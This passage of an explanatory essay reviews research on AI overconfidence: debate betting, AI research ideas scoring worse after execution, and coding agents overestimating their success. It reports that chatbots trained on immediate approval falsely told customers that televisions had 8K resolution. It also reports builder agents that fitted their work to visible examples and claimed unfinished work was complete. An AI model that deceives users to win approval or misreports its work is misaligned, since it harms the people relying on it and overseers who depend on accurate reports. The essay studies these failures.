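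In a debate with one winner and one loser, the average chance of winning must be 50%. Prasad and Nguyen could therefore measure overconfidence across all the models without knowing who had won any debate. This was useful because the AI judges they tried disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% at the start of a debate to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates above 75%. Seeing an opponent's arguments should raise a debater's confidence about as often as it lowers it, so the average should not have risen.

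Differences in ability can't explain this, because the same thing happened when models debated copies of themselves. When they were told that their opponent was equally capable, their confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% on average but still rose to 57.1%.

This is what Moore and Healy call overplacement, but it is less clearly an attempt to impress. In one version, each model's opponent could see its bets, and the opening bets averaged 63.5%, almost the same as the 64.1% when bets were private. If the models had been bluffing, their public bets should have been higher. But only the opponent saw those bets, and there is less reason to bluff to an opponent than to whoever picks the winner.

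College debaters aren't much better calibrated than the models. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

When the prompt told models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could win, their confidence rose by about 3 points over the debate instead of 10 or 11, though it still started at 67%. A hospital manager who asks each of two AI systems whether its plan is the better one should expect both to say yes.

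### When researchers carry out AI ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out proposals, a step that debates about policy leave out. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The AI ideas, which came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher.

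Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one idea on a topic of their choice. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores on a ten-point scale.

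| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones. Afterward, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, though with 43 projects these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The AI ideas' scores also fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was reliable on all four measures.

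The comparison with human ideas makes the result much more convincing. Reviewers are bound to find more faults in a finished experiment than in a proposal, and the overall score of the human ideas did fall by 0.63. But tougher reviewing alone would have lowered the effectiveness scores of both the human and the AI ideas, and the human score barely changed while the AI score fell by 1.88.

The researchers might also have executed the AI ideas less well. Those assigned AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those assigned human ideas. In six cases they replaced an expensive study that used human raters with an automatic evaluation, which removed a part that had impressed at least one early reviewer. But Si and colleagues found the same pattern without those six, and reviewers rated the AI and human projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

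The early reviewers had often assumed an idea would work when they rated it. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". But the main job of someone judging a plan is to assess whether it will work. Reviewers of the proposals also rarely noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs or doubtful measures of success, all of which became obvious once they could look at an experiment. In most cases, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward.

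This could happen without any false claims in the proposals, because the judges themselves were optimistic about the ideas. Si and colleagues did not measure how confident the proposals sounded. An idea can look effective because it is detailed and fashionable, and a system trained on a great many papers should be good at producing such ideas.

Selection may have helped as well. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many honest estimates tends to be too high, should not have inflated the human reviewers' ratings. It affects the estimates used for selection, and here a model did the ranking before the reviewers rated the surviving ideas afresh.

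Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 4,000 ideas are equally good and the ranking picks the one it overrates most, by about 3.6 standard deviations. Reviewers will overrate that idea by about 1.8 standard deviations if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the ranking's errors, and not at all if the errors are unrelated. Selection can explain the gap only to the extent that the same features lead both models and experts to rate an idea highly. That seems likely, but the study can't show whether the chosen idea was overrated by chance or the system writes appealing but ineffective ideas every time.

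The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the system that wrote them used a 2024 model. Newer models may propose ideas that do better when tested, but the finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date.

### Approval before and after the consequences

If judges approve plans that later disappoint, one remedy is to ask for their approval after they see how the plans turn out. Liang and colleagues tested this by training some chatbots on approval given in foresight and others on approval given in hindsight.

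Their main experiment simulated a shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three options. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and features, but the customer couldn't see all of it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and decided what to buy. It also compared pairs of conversations and judged which service was better. Under *immediate feedback*, it made this comparison before learning how the purchase turned out. Under *hindsight feedback*, it first learned, for example, whether the television had 8K resolution.

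Liang and colleagues recorded the customer's satisfaction and also calculated how good the purchase was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

During training on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose steadily while the quality of purchases fell. With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, the average score ended below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and purchase quality. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none of them had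 it.

The pattern was similar when the chatbots recommended restaurants and university courses. In an online study, human users who had the hindsight-trained chatbot also made better choices and were more satisfied than those who had the other one.

This is the clearest case of overstatement among the experiments described here. The chatbot had the correct table, so it didn't need to guess, and its claims got worse as training rewarded it for pleasing the customer. Like El and Zou's models, it competed only against another version of its own conversation.

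A simulated shop can look up a television's resolution, but simulating a plan requires predicting what would happen. Hiding the proposer's wording from the simulation removes the reward for boasting, as Liang and colleagues intend, but doesn't make the prediction accurate. If the simulating model predicts that 90% of such plans succeed when only 60% do, judges will still approve too many.

### How well agents predict their own success

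Models seem to be far too optimistic about whether AI agents will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 100 difficult programming tasks, each requiring changes to existing software. For every task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started, at several points during it, or after reading the finished code. This agent could read the files but not run the tests.

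The table compares the estimates made after the work with the real success rates. The last two columns give the chance that an agent would rate a successful attempt above a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | Success rated above failure, before the work | Success rated above failure, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
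| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The forecasts were between 34 and 55 points too high. Reading the finished code didn't help the agents tell good work from bad. All three did slightly worse than before the work began, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the task was. The early reviewers of AI research ideas may have made a similar mistake.

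Forecasts made during the work were lower but no more useful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its real success rate. Its forecasts fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a manager who watched an AI system's forecasts fall over the weekend would have learned very little about whether the move was going badly.

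Nobody was choosing between these agents, and they gained nothing by giving high numbers. Their forecasts therefore look like honest errors, at least in the sense that they weren't meant to sway a judge. They could still reflect a habit from training, since reward models have given higher scores to answers that state more confidence. A model that has learned to give high numbers may give them to everyone, much as Van Zant suggested that human advisors might keep exaggerating out of habit.

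The models' estimates were too high in every combination of estimator and code author, so bias toward their own code doesn't explain the forecasts either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than code from a different developer's model, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

Asking several AI systems for a second opinion may not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models predicted success for tasks that usually failed. Three optimistic forecasts for the hospital's plan would therefore be weak evidence that it will work.

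Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate worked better. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that ended up failing. The change added an identifier to a list of fields, but the reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance. Across all tasks, this instruction reduced GPT's calibration error from 42 points to 30 and Claude's from 37 to 24.

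For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's error to 1 point by adjusting its ordinary forecasts to fit the known results. A manager with a record of similar jobs could correct her expectations the same way, but the adjustment leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't help her pick the better plan.

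Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues, who asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before and during the work. They found that every model tested was overconfident. These results describe models up to the start of 2026. The gap between predicted and actual success may already have changed, because a model that solves more tasks will look better calibrated even if its forecasts stay the same.

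A more recent study suggests that the problem continues after the work is done. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other AI agents to a written specification. The builders often fitted their work to the examples they could see and delivered programs that looked complete but didn't run properly. They also claimed to have finished things when their own records contradicted this. That is harder to call an honest error, since the agents had the evidence available, but it doesn't show that they intended to mislead, because they may not have checked their records.

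### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies described here varies competition and also measures the stated chance that a plan will succeed. Ma and colleagues varied competition but measured praise. Prasad and Nguyen measured the stated chance of winning a debate, always against an opponent. Kaddour and colleagues measured the stated chance of completing a task, with no rival and nobody to persuade. Radzevick and Moore's experiments, which compared human advisors with and without rivals, still have no close counterpart for AI plans.

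Researchers could adapt Kaddour and colleagues' method to test whether competition makes agents overstate their chances of success. They could ask an agent for its chance of completing a task in three situations: when nothing depends on the answer, when a person will decide whether to give it the job, and when that person is also considering another agent. The task and the agent's ability would stay the same, so any rise in the forecast from the first situation to the second would come from seeking approval, and any further rise in the third would come from having a rival. Without the first situation, a researcher who saw competing agents forecast a 73% chance of success but succeed 35% of the time might blame competition for overconfidence the agents would have shown anyway.

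Some models would make poor subjects for these experiments. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of its chance of success, given before starting work, was 99%, so competing with a rival could hardly raise it.
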